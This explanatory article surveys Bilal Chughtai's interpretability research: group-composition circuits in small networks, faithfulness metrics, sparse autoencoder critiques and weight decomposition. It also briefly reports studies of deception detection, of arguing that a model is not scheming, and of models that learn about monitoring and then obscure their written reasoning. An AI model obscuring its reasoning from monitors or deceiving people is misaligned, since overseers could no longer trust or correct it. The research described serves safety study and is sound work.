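# Bilal Chughtai's writing on mechanistic interpretability

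## Who Bilal Chughtai is and what he has published

Bilal Chughtai is a researcher at Google DeepMind. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. A neural network turns numbers representing an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into numbers representing an answer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the steps of this calculation by adjusting the network's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, until the answers come out right. The trained network therefore works without anyone knowing how. Many interpretability researchers, including Chughtai, hope their work will make AI systems safer, for instance by letting a developer catch a model deceiving someone.

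His publications run from a 2023 paper on tiny networks that learn a problem in pure mathematics to 2026 work on Gemini, Google's family of commercial models. In between, he and his co-authors wrote about when to believe an explanation of a network and whether a full explanation is a sensible goal. He wrote nearly all of this with other people, so the positions in it are usually a team's rather than his alone.

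### Career

Chughtai studied mathematics at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, from 2017 to 2021 and left with a BA and an MMath. He writes in *About me*, an early personal page, that he took almost only theoretical physics courses towards the end. He then worked as a scientific software engineer at the Met Office, the British weather service. He entered AI safety through MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars, then called SERI MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS lists his project under its Summer 2022 cohort. His supervisor was Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* profile. Chughtai later joined Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still gave Apollo as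 his affiliation in January 2025. That same month he wrote, in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, that he was about to start on the safety team of a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models. By December 2025 he was signing strategy statements as a member of Nanda's team. He was still publishing with the team in June 2026, and the research organisation FAR.AI lists him at Google DeepMind on its page *Bilal Chughtai*.

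### Where he publishes, and with whom

He publishes on his personal website, in conference and journal papers, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss one another's work. The three overlap a good deal, since several of the forum posts announce papers and his guide to keeping a to-do list is on both his website and LessWrong.

He posts on LessWrong as bilalchughtai. His twenty newest posts there date from 12 July 2024 to 20 June 2026. He wrote six alone and fourteen with others, and twelve of the joint posts are technical. Three of these, from July 2024, respectively cover the scores researchers use to check their explanations of a network, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and how a model tracks word positions. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* followed on 8 January 2025, and the announcements of *Open Problems* and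 a paper on detecting deception came within a month. A second paper, on the difficulty of testing deception detectors, appeared on 3 December 2025.

His technical posts from 2026 deal more with the behaviour of current language models. In March he and his co-authors posted about models that learn from documents about monitoring and then obscure their written reasoning, and in May they released the work as a paper. Three more posts, published within nine days in June, cover automated agents that look for differences between two models, the stage of training that gives Gemini its safety properties, and the transparency of Google's DiffusionGemma model.

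The other two joint posts, both dated 1 December 2025, set out research strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* has eight authors: Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith. They write as the Google DeepMind team and announce its turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Its companion, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, covers what researchers in the field should work on to help artificial general intelligence turn out well.

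Chughtai has posted six items under his name alone. Five are full posts about careers, working habits or business, and none reports a technical result. In November 2024 he urged readers to consider applying for PhDs. In December he recommended remapping the caps lock key and summarised *Zero to One*, Peter Thiel's book on start-ups. He published the post on working at a frontier lab in January 2025 and *An opinionated guide to building a good to-do system* in August. The sixth item is a thread for short notes, which he opened in July 2024. His individual opinions on technical points appear only in comment threads, where he answers questions about his teams' work as bilalchughtai. In one reply he grants that experiments can give some signal about whether a feature has causal effects, but objects that this is "not ambitious enough" as a standard.

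Chughtai's papers are also shared work. ML Anthology's *Chughtai, Bilal* page has nine entries from 2023 to 2025, three of which are workshop versions of papers that also appear at full length. He is first author on only one of these projects, the study of small networks, which is listed in both full and workshop versions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives an unusually clear account of who did what: Chughtai led the project, wrote the code and the text, and ran every experiment. Lawrence Chan helped to frame and edit the results. Nanda supervised and worked out the complete version of the paper's central algorithm, starting from an idea of Sam Marks, who is not an author. The evidence that networks use this algorithm is largely Chughtai's work.

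His share of the other papers is harder to determine. He is second author of *Open Problems*, the first deception paper, and a 2024 dataset that tests what language models know about themselves and their situation. *Open Problems* has 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits. Lee Sharkey and Chughtai are listed first and are the corresponding authors, which suggests that they did much of the work, but readers can't tell which sentences either of them wrote. He is twelfth of fifteen authors on a paper about tampering with models to test them more rigorously.

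ML Anthology's list is also incomplete. The bibliographic database CSAuthors, on its page *Bilal Chughtai*, adds a 2024 preprint on how a developer might argue that a model is not secretly scheming. Conmy's publication list includes another paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on which Chughtai is the fourth of seven authors.

### The basic terms

A small invented example can explain the terms these papers assume readers know. In it, a network takes a picture and assigns it one of four labels: red square, red circle, blue square or blue circle. The network has layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those in the layer before. The middle layer has four units, or neurons, each holding one number. The first responds to redness, the second to blueness, the third to corners and the fourth to curved edges.

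When the network processes a picture of a red square, the four neurons take the values 1, 0, 1, 0. These values are *activations*, and they change from picture to picture. To score the label "red square", the last layer multiplies the values of the redness and corner neurons by 3 and the other two by 0, then adds up the results. The multipliers are *weights*. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every picture. The other labels have their own weights and are scored the same way.

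The scores are *logits*. For the red square they come to 6 for "red square", 3 for "red circle", 3 for "blue square" and 0 for "blue circle". A standard formula turns them into probabilities: if $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This gives the right answer about 91 per cent, the two half-right answers between 4 and 5 per cent each, and "blue circle" almost nothing. Language models work the same way, but their labels are the tens of thousands of word fragments that could come next in a text.

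A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as redness or the presence of corners. This definition is loose. Redness could count as a feature because the activations vary with it, because people have a word for it, or because later layers rely on it, and these criteria can pick out different features. Chughtai and colleagues remark in a footnote that a satisfying definition is "surprisingly hard" to give. They avoid the problem in their own paper because they can work out from the mathematics of the task what the features should be, which nobody can do for a network that writes English.

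A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out one task. In the example, the redness and blueness neurons, with the weights that lead from them to the four labels, make up a colour circuit. The corner and curve neurons belong to a shape circuit. The two circuits combine only when the last layer adds up the scores. A researcher new to this network sees only a table of unnamed weights and a row of activations for each picture, and has to work out from these what each part does.

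Researchers can test a guess about a circuit by *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting part of the computation to see what depends on it. Suppose a researcher sets the redness neuron to 0 while the network processes the red square. The logits become 3 for "red square" and "blue square", and 0 for "red circle" and "blue circle". The output still distinguishes squares from circles but no longer distinguishes red from blue, which is good evidence that the neuron carried the colour.

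This method can mislead, however. If she sets the blueness neuron to 0 on the same picture, nothing changes, because it was already at 0. Someone who had tested only red pictures would conclude that the neuron has no effect. The outcome can also depend on whether she replaces the neuron's value with zero, its average, or its value on another picture. The July 2024 paper on checking explanations is about such choices. According to the summary on FAR.AI's page *Bilal Chughtai*, the scores that researchers report for their circuits partly reflect their own methodological choices. In the 2023 paper, Chughtai and colleagues ablated the parts that were necessary under their explanation, to check that performance collapsed, and then ablated what they had classed as noise, to check that performance survived. The second test matters because a proposed circuit can contain necessary parts and still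 leave out others.

So far each neuron has had one function, but training does not guarantee that. If we shrink the middle layer to two neurons, and redness adds 1 to both while corners add 1 to the first and subtract 1 from the second, the activations are as follows.

| Picture | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 2 | 0 |
| Blue square | 1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 |

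The first neuron has the same value for a red circle and a blue square, so its value alone doesn't reliably indicate colour or shape. But half the first neuron's value plus half the second's equals 1 for both red pictures and 0 for both blue ones. A *linear probe* is a classifier that uses a weighted sum like this to identify a property. To build one, a researcher records activations for many pictures whose colour she already knows, and a computer finds the weights that best separate red from blue. The deception papers use the same method to separate a language model's honest answers from its deceptive ones. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. The researcher has to choose which property to look for, and a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the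 network uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant for cases where the researcher does not know what to look for. Suppose some of the pictures have stripes, and stripes subtract 1 from the first neuron and leave the second unchanged. Two neurons now represent three features, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features occur together. A red striped square has all three and would give the activations (1, 0), which could also mean "half red, half cornered, no stripes".

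The autoencoder is a second, small network that trains on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually with many more entries than there are neurons, and rewrites each set of activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them. In a common version, it learns directions $d_i$ and non-negative amounts $f_i$ that make

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

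as small as possible. The first term punishes a bad copy. The second punishes using many entries at once, and the number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In the example a good dictionary would hold (1, 1) for red, (1, −1) for corners and (−1, 0) for stripes, and the autoencoder would write the red square's (2, 0) as one unit of red plus one of corners. It supplies no names. A person, or another model, has to look at which pictures switch an entry on and decide that it means "red".

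Researchers disagree about whether a second network is needed to untangle a model's neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Almost no neuron in its last layer made sense by itself, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure is for one layer of an image network. If it also holds for large language models, researchers could study the neurons directly and would need a second network much less.

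## How small networks learn group operations, and whether they all learn the same thing

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights usually end up with the same internal workings. If so, findings from small networks should carry over to large ones. Otherwise, Chughtai and colleagues argue, researchers should focus on automated tools that work directly on the models they care about. The team tested the hypothesis on a family of tasks from group theory.

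### Groups, representations and characters

A *finite group* is a finite set of elements with a rule for combining any two to get an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where sums wrap round after 4, so 2 + 4 gives 1. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, called S5. In S5, ab means applying b and then a, and ab can differ from ba. The network receives two elements, a and b, and has to output ab.

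A *representation* gives each element g an invertible square matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), which means that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For addition modulo 5, the matrix for each number k can rotate the plane by k fifths of a full turn. A representation is *irreducible* if it doesn't contain a smaller one, meaning that its matrices don't all map the same smaller, nonzero subspace to itself. Each finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, counting those that differ only by a change of basis as the same, and all its other representations are combinations of them.

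The *character* of a representation ρ is the trace of its matrices, χ(g) = tr ρ(g), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If ρ(g) is a real matrix with d rows, its trace is at most d, and equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Repeating any group element enough times gives the identity, so the eigenvalues of ρ(g) are complex numbers of length 1, and d such numbers add up to d only if each one equals 1.

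### The proposed algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks use this fact, in a procedure they call group composition via representations:

1. Map a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the logit tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which equals χ(abc⁻¹).

When c = ab, the element abc⁻¹ is the identity and the logit is at its maximum. No other c reaches this maximum if ρ is *faithful*, meaning that it assigns a different matrix to each element.

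Take addition modulo 5 with a = 2 and b = 4. At frequency 1, the matrices rotate by 144 and 288 degrees. Their product rotates by 432 degrees, which is the same as 72, the rotation for 1. A rotation by angle θ has trace 2cos θ, so the score of candidate c is

$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{5}\right)$$

The group has a second irreducible representation by rotations, frequency 2, which turns twice as far for each number.

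| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.618 | 0.618 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.618 | 0.618 | −1 |

Either frequency alone picks out the right answer, but the lead is larger when the network adds the two. With only frequency 1, the right answer leads its neighbours by about 1.4, and with both frequencies it leads every other answer by 5.

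Nanda, Chan and three others had already reverse-engineered a network that adds modulo 113. They found that it used sines and cosines of the inputs at several frequencies, and combined them through trigonometric identities into logits of the form cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113). That account is a special case of the new one. The sines and cosines are the entries of rotation matrices, multiplying two such matrices applies the identities, and each frequency k is one irreducible representation.

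### What the S5 network does

The main experiment used S5. The network had a layer that turned each input into a list of numbers, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a final layer that produced 120 logits. Each hidden neuron added up its inputs and applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The network trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible input pairs.

S5 has six useful irreducible representations. The *sign* representation has one dimension and gives +1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The *standard* representation has four dimensions, and its character is the number of objects that a reordering leaves in place, minus 1. The standard score for a candidate c is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation, called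 *standard-sign*. Of the other three, two have five dimensions and one has six.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the characters of just two of these, sign and standard, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. When they replaced the logits with this approximation, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70 per cent. (The loss measures how little probability the network gives to the right answer. It is zero when the right answer gets all the probability and about 4.8 when the network guesses evenly among 120 options.) The layers on either side of the hidden layer also used these two representations almost exclusively.

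Ablation also supported the account. The trained network's loss was 2.38 × 10⁻⁶. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard matrix of ab raised it to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the sign part raised it only to 0.0009, and removing the parts that depended on a or b separately made no difference.

These networks also *grok*, meaning they fit their training examples early and much later suddenly start to get unseen examples right. In the main S5 run, the network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 2,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its loss on other pairs fell only between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. The team measured the general circuit separately from the memorised answers and found that it had been forming gradually between memorisation and this drop. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a training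 penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary circuits.

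To test both, the team trained networks on seven groups: two of modular addition, two of polygon symmetries, and S5, S6 and A5 (the even reorderings of five objects). They trained two architectures on each group, the simple network above and a one-layer transformer, using four random seeds per combination to set the starting weights. They also trained the simple network on S5 with 50 seeds.

Chughtai and his co-authors accept weak universality because they found signs of the algorithm in every case. For every group and architecture, a few representations explained more than 93 per cent of the variance in the input and output weights, on average. The algorithm fit modular addition less well. In transformers adding modulo 118, keeping only the terms that the algorithm needs raised the average loss from 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.255, so at least one of the four networks depended on something other than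 those terms.

They reject strong universality mainly because of the 50 S5 runs. Most networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. Standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did. The team had wrongly expected networks to use no representation above four dimensions and to choose arbitrarily between the two four-dimensional ones. The networks learned standard more often than standard-sign, although standard-sign performs better for the same total size of weights. They consistently learned the sign representation first but followed no strict order of dimension after that. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simple networks despite having more parameters.

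A researcher who studied only the main S5 network would have seen two of the six possible circuits. Chughtai and his coauthors recommend checking any explanation on many models, and they hope researchers can still draw up a "periodic table" of the features that networks choose from. The evidence for variation is strongest for the simple network on S5, since four seeds can show that networks differ but not how often.

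### The missing multiplication

The second step of the algorithm, in which the hidden layer multiplies two matrices, has the weakest support. In the neurons that handle the standard representation, the matrix of ab accounts for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, while the separate matrices of a and b account for 39.6 and 37.1 per cent. None of the three explains the other 12.1 per cent. The small share for ab is consistent with the algorithm, because a neuron that adds its inputs before applying a ReLU will also contain terms from each input, and ablation showed that the final layer does not use those terms. But these results do not explain how a ReLU layer multiplies matrices.

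Chughtai and colleagues answer this fully only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. If s and t are the signs of a and b, four neurons are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)=2st$$

For larger matrices they expect something similar with more neurons, but they did not trace it in the weights. They recovered the matrix of ab from the hidden layer, but this doesn't show that the network works this way. The final layer only takes weighted sums, so if the logits follow the standard character, weighted sums of the hidden neurons must contain the matrix of ab, however the network computed it.

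### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture on S5 and S6 and proposed a different mechanism. It relies on *subgroups*, which are subsets that are themselves groups, and their *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks made by combining every member of a subgroup with a given element. For instance, the 24 reorderings in S5 that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Its cosets divide all 120 reorderings into five blocks according to where they send object 1.

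Suppose a neuron detects whether ab moves an object from place 1 to place 5. Reordering b moves the object from place 1 to some middle place k. Reordering a then moves whatever is in some middle place m to place 5. So ab makes the move exactly when k and m are the same. The network gives the five middle places five different numbers, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron receives the number for m from a and minus the number for k from b, and these add up to 0 exactly when ab makes the move. There are 25 pairs of start and end places, and together they identify ab without any matrices.

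Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 S5 networks and 100 S6 networks, searching every subgroup for the one whose cosets best fitted each neuron. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons varied less within some subgroup's cosets than they did overall, and most were almost constant within them. In 126 of the S5 networks, removing the neurons that failed this test did not reduce accuracy. The team also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which should help if only the difference between zero and non-zero matters. Average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

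They argue that most of the 2023 evidence fits their account equally well. A network that counts the cosets that ab and c share will produce logits that follow the character, because the standard character is also a count of objects sent to the same place. They could not find matrix lookup tables or matrix multiplication in the weights, except for the sign representation. Chughtai and colleagues had already reported in an appendix that a two-dimensional plot of the input weights grouped S5 into cosets, but they weren't sure that this meant anything.

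### Reconciling the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on S5 and found that in every network, each neuron used a single irreducible representation and was concentrated on cosets. In their view, both earlier teams described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

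Their explanation starts from a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation merely shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Measuring the five vectors along one fixed direction gives five numbers, which play the same role as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. Each neuron handles one pair of start and end places, and when it is active it lowers the logit of every candidate that makes that move. In this case their formula simplifies to

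$$\text{score}(c)=\text{constant}-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{m_j}-v_{k_j}\right)$$

Here k_j is the place to which b sends object j, m_j is the place from which a would have to move it for the result to match c, and v is the number assigned to each place. If c = ab, k_j and m_j are the same for every object, and c loses no points. If c is wrong, the m_j are the same five places as the k_j but in a different order. The five differences then add up to 0 without all being 0, so at least one is positive and c loses points. The representation's matrices govern the computation, as the first team thought, but the network never has to multiply arbitrary matrices.

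This also solves the puzzle of the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for standard and ten for standard-sign. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so standard needs at least 25 neurons and standard-sign at least 100. Wu and colleagues report that how often each representation appeared in the 2023 runs follows the size of these sets, not the dimension. The choice of representation still varies with the seed, but it is less arbitrary than it looked.

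They tested each explanation more strictly than ablation allows, by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input. With their own explanation, they proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time on average. With the coset explanation, they could not prove any minimum accuracy for any of the networks, although they admit that their proof may have been too pessimistic a translation of it. In many of the networks where their proof failed, they found either that the neurons did not share a fixed direction or that some pairs of vectors were missing. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

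They also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got similar results. The absolute-value result is therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it first appears.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Exact cosets can't explain addition modulo a prime such as 113, because the only subgroups of a group of prime size are the identity and the whole group. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, extend the idea to *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that lie close together when we arrange the numbers around a circle in steps that suit a neuron's frequency. In the modulo 5 example, a neuron that follows a cosine at frequency 1 is positive on 4, 0 and 1, which are neighbours on the circle.

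McCracken and colleagues prove that ReLU neurons with this cosine shape are active only on approximate cosets or, in deeper layers, on combinations of them, and that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their experiments cover simple networks and transformers of one to four layers, including two circuits that earlier researchers had treated as different algorithms. This is again weak universality, at a more abstract level, and it remains a conjecture for group operations other than modular addition. They also write that the coset work refuted the 2023 universality claim, which goes too far, since Wu's team found single representations and cosets together in every network they examined.

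In 2026 two teams began to prove what training does, instead of inspecting the result. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate where that is different. It also shows that within this representation the neuron keeps only a rank-one matrix pattern, meaning a column multiplied by a row. Neurons in Wu's circuits have this form too. The proof supports the 2023 observation that neurons cluster by representation, but under narrower conditions: the network squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, trains on every pair and starts with very small outputs. Because no pairs are left unseen, the proof cannot cover grokking.

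Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, revive part of strong universality. They study networks that combine k elements at once and start from weights close to zero. Under some further assumptions, they prove that such networks learn one representation at a time, in an order set by the group and by how the inputs encode its elements. With the plainest encoding, a real representation of dimension d has a priority proportional to

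$$d^{-(k-1)/2}$$

A four-dimensional representation thus has half the priority of a one-dimensional representation when k = 2, but only a sixteenth when k = 5. The paper calls this "a form of strong universality" and suggests that the 2023 team missed the ordering because the effect is slight for pairs. However, the claim is only about order under fixed conditions, and a different encoding can change the order.

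The two theories may seem to disagree about dimension, but they concern different things. He and colleagues counted how many neurons settled on each representation, whereas Marchetti and colleagues predicted which one a network learns first. In experiments on S4, the reorderings of four objects, He and colleagues found that more neurons settled on higher-dimensional representations, because a random start gives those a larger share of the weights. Neither proof covers ReLU networks, and dimension alone can't explain why the S5 networks preferred standard to standard-sign. The best available explanation for that is still the number of neurons each circuit needs.

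## How to tell whether an interpretation of a model is right

Two teams studied the same kind of S5 network and described different mechanisms, though both supported their accounts with ablations. Group theory at least gave them a short list of candidate mechanisms. Researchers who study language models have no such list, so they rely more on general tests of whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Chughtai and his co-authors have examined the weaknesses of these tests since 2024.

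### What a faithfulness score measures

A circuit is *faithful* to the extent that it reproduces the full model's behaviour on some task. Researchers usually measure this by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the score depends heavily on how the ablation is done.

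Their main case is a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". The score compares the logits of the two names:

$$\frac{\text{lead of the right name with only the circuit intact}}{\text{lead of the right name in the full model}}\times 100$$

If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the full model and by 3 with only the circuit intact, the score is 75 per cent. The team that discovered the circuit reported 87 per cent.

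That team had replaced the outputs of whole components with their averages over similar sentences. But it had described its circuit as a set of connections between components, so Miller and colleagues cut the connections outside the circuit instead. The median score rose well above 100 per cent, which means the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This test was the closest to the original claim, and the team would have trusted their circuit much less if they had run this test.

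Smaller choices also affected the scores, which fell when the replacement values came from another sentence instead of an average, and rose when the team calculated a percentage for each sentence before averaging. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The average can therefore be good even when the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many sentences.

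Miller and colleagues then used a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position in a string, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information carried by one of its connections is each character's position. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit. It doesn't belong if the test is to replace its value with one from another string, which changes nothing because the positions are the same in every string. An earlier benchmark had used zeroing to define the correct circuit but replacement to run three automatic circuit-finding methods, and the methods seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both and made every method work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

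They conclude that a circuit can be correct only relative to a set of prompts and an ablation method. Researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should replace activations with zeros, while those who take that behavior for granted should replace them with averages. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination of choices.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

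Clear reporting can fix much of that problem, but a circuit also has to be made of the right parts. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a joint post Chughtai published in January 2025 while at Apollo Research, is about methods that look for these parts in one layer's activations at a time. Its main example is sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but its argument also covers principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and inspecting single neurons.

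The Apollo team distinguishes two things that such methods might find. *Features of the activations* help explain the statistical patterns in a layer's activations. One possible definition is the set of features that describes the activations in the fewest bits. *Features of the model* are the variables that the network uses in its computations. The team defines them as the features that give the simplest graph of the whole network, where each node is a feature and each arrow shows that one feature helps to compute another. The team gives four reasons why studying layers in isolation will probably find features of the activations.

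Activations can contain patterns that the network never uses. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will still appear in its activations, and a researcher may think that the network has learned it. Real data reflects far more relationships than any finite network can use. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* linked this to a finding that SAEs can "interpret" transformers with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so the features that SAEs find in it presumably come from the data, although the commenter noted that the automated labelling system may explain part of the result.

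An SAE can also divide up the right information in the wrong way. If activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, an SAE might cover it with 500 entries, each for a short segment. The network might instead use 100 directions, which are coarser along most of the curve but finer in the few places that matter to later layers. The activations alone don't show where those places are. The team reports that SAEs split a curve into short segments like this at the start of GPT-2, where the curve represents each word's position in the text.

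### Red squares

The third problem concerns combinations of properties. Suppose a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose also that red, blue, square and circle each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to the other three, so that the activations for a red square are "red" plus "square". An SAE with four entries of length 1 can reproduce these activations perfectly in two ways.

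| Dictionary | Copy of a red square | Entries in use | Sum of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 1 × red + 1 × square | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1.41 × red square | 1 | 1.41 |

Both copies are exact, so the SAE learns the one with the lower penalty for using entries, which is the four combinations. Adjusting the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because the combinations have the lower penalty at every useful setting.

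A second network could have identical activations in this layer but later layers that respond specifically to red squares. The combined dictionary would be right for this second network, even though it is wrong for the first. An SAE trained only on this layer's activations can't distinguish the two networks.

A co-author later explained in the comments that SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, describing them would take nine entries for the combinations but only six for the separate colours and shapes, so a well-tuned SAE would keep colour and shape apart. However, the network might still be using the combinations, since its features need not be the ones that give the shortest description.

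### Ten neurons that compute a square

The fourth problem is that calculations leave by-products. Suppose a network computes x² with one layer of ten ReLU neurons. For x between 0 and 10, it could use the neurons $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)$, with i from 0 to 9, and the sum

$$x^2 \approx a_0 + 2a_1 + 2a_2 + \dots + 2a_9$$

At x = 3 the neurons hold 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The result is exact at whole numbers and at most 0.25 too high between them.

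The next layer receives only this sum, so it uses just one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations, (1, 2, 2, …, 2), and is unaffected by the nine at right angles to it. We can't identify this direction from the activations alone. PCA would give the first neuron, which ranges from 0 to 10, much more weight than the last, which ranges from 0 to 1, but the next layer gives the last neuron twice the weight of the first. An SAE probably wouldn't find the direction either.

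In this small case, anyone can find the answer in the next layer's weights. The team expects real networks to be harder. They describe a layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions that each need ten neurons. The functions have to share neurons, and perhaps only one direction per function matters later. An SAE would find many directions that look meaningful because each is related to some function, but their effects on the next layer would be very hard to follow.

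### Objections and replies

One commenter found that PCA does recover the right direction in the x² example if we apply it to gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each neuron changes. But gradients depend on the later weights, so this result supports the team's claim that a method needs information from outside the layer.

Others suggested testing features by steering, or changing a feature and watching the output. If the output changes as expected, the feature has a causal effect. Chughtai asked how anyone would know what the ideal result looks like, or tell a true feature from a direction merely close to one. In the x² network, raising the first neuron changes the output even though that neuron is not the quantity the next layer uses. Another commenter argued that reliable tests would still be valuable because researchers could use them to compare methods and search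 for better ones. That is a good reason to run the tests, but researchers still need another method to find candidates to test.

A commenter also objected that a basis people can read may be enough. A dictionary with "red square" and "red circle" still shows which concepts are present, and a researcher can combine the effects of the two to find the effect of red. One of the authors replied that this would equally justify using the raw neurons, which represent the activations without error, and that if researchers have to study later layers to piece the features together, decomposing one layer has not achieved its purpose. The commenter answered that concepts are much harder to read from raw neurons.

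This disagreement is partly about what the interpretation is for. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents a concept can use the wrong dictionary, as long as its entries really are readable. Someone who wants to edit the model, or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, has a greater need to know which variables the model uses.

The authors also granted that their examples are not conclusive, and pointed out that they wrote only "may be" in the title. The examples prove that these methods can go wrong, but they don't show how often this happens in trained language models.

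### Decomposing the weights

The post suggests making better guesses about a network's structure, using information from several layers, or decomposing the weights themselves. Apollo was already trying to decompose weights. In the same month, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that splits a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. The paper acknowledged that the method was still difficult to use on anything larger than toy models.

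A successor now works on a small language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes to one direction in its output, u. For any input, the method marks the fewest pieces it can as necessary. The output must then stay intact when any combination of the others is partly or completely removed, and training searches for the combinations that damage the output most. This partly solves the problem that Miller and colleagues identified, because an explanation can no longer score well through a lucky choice of what to ablate.

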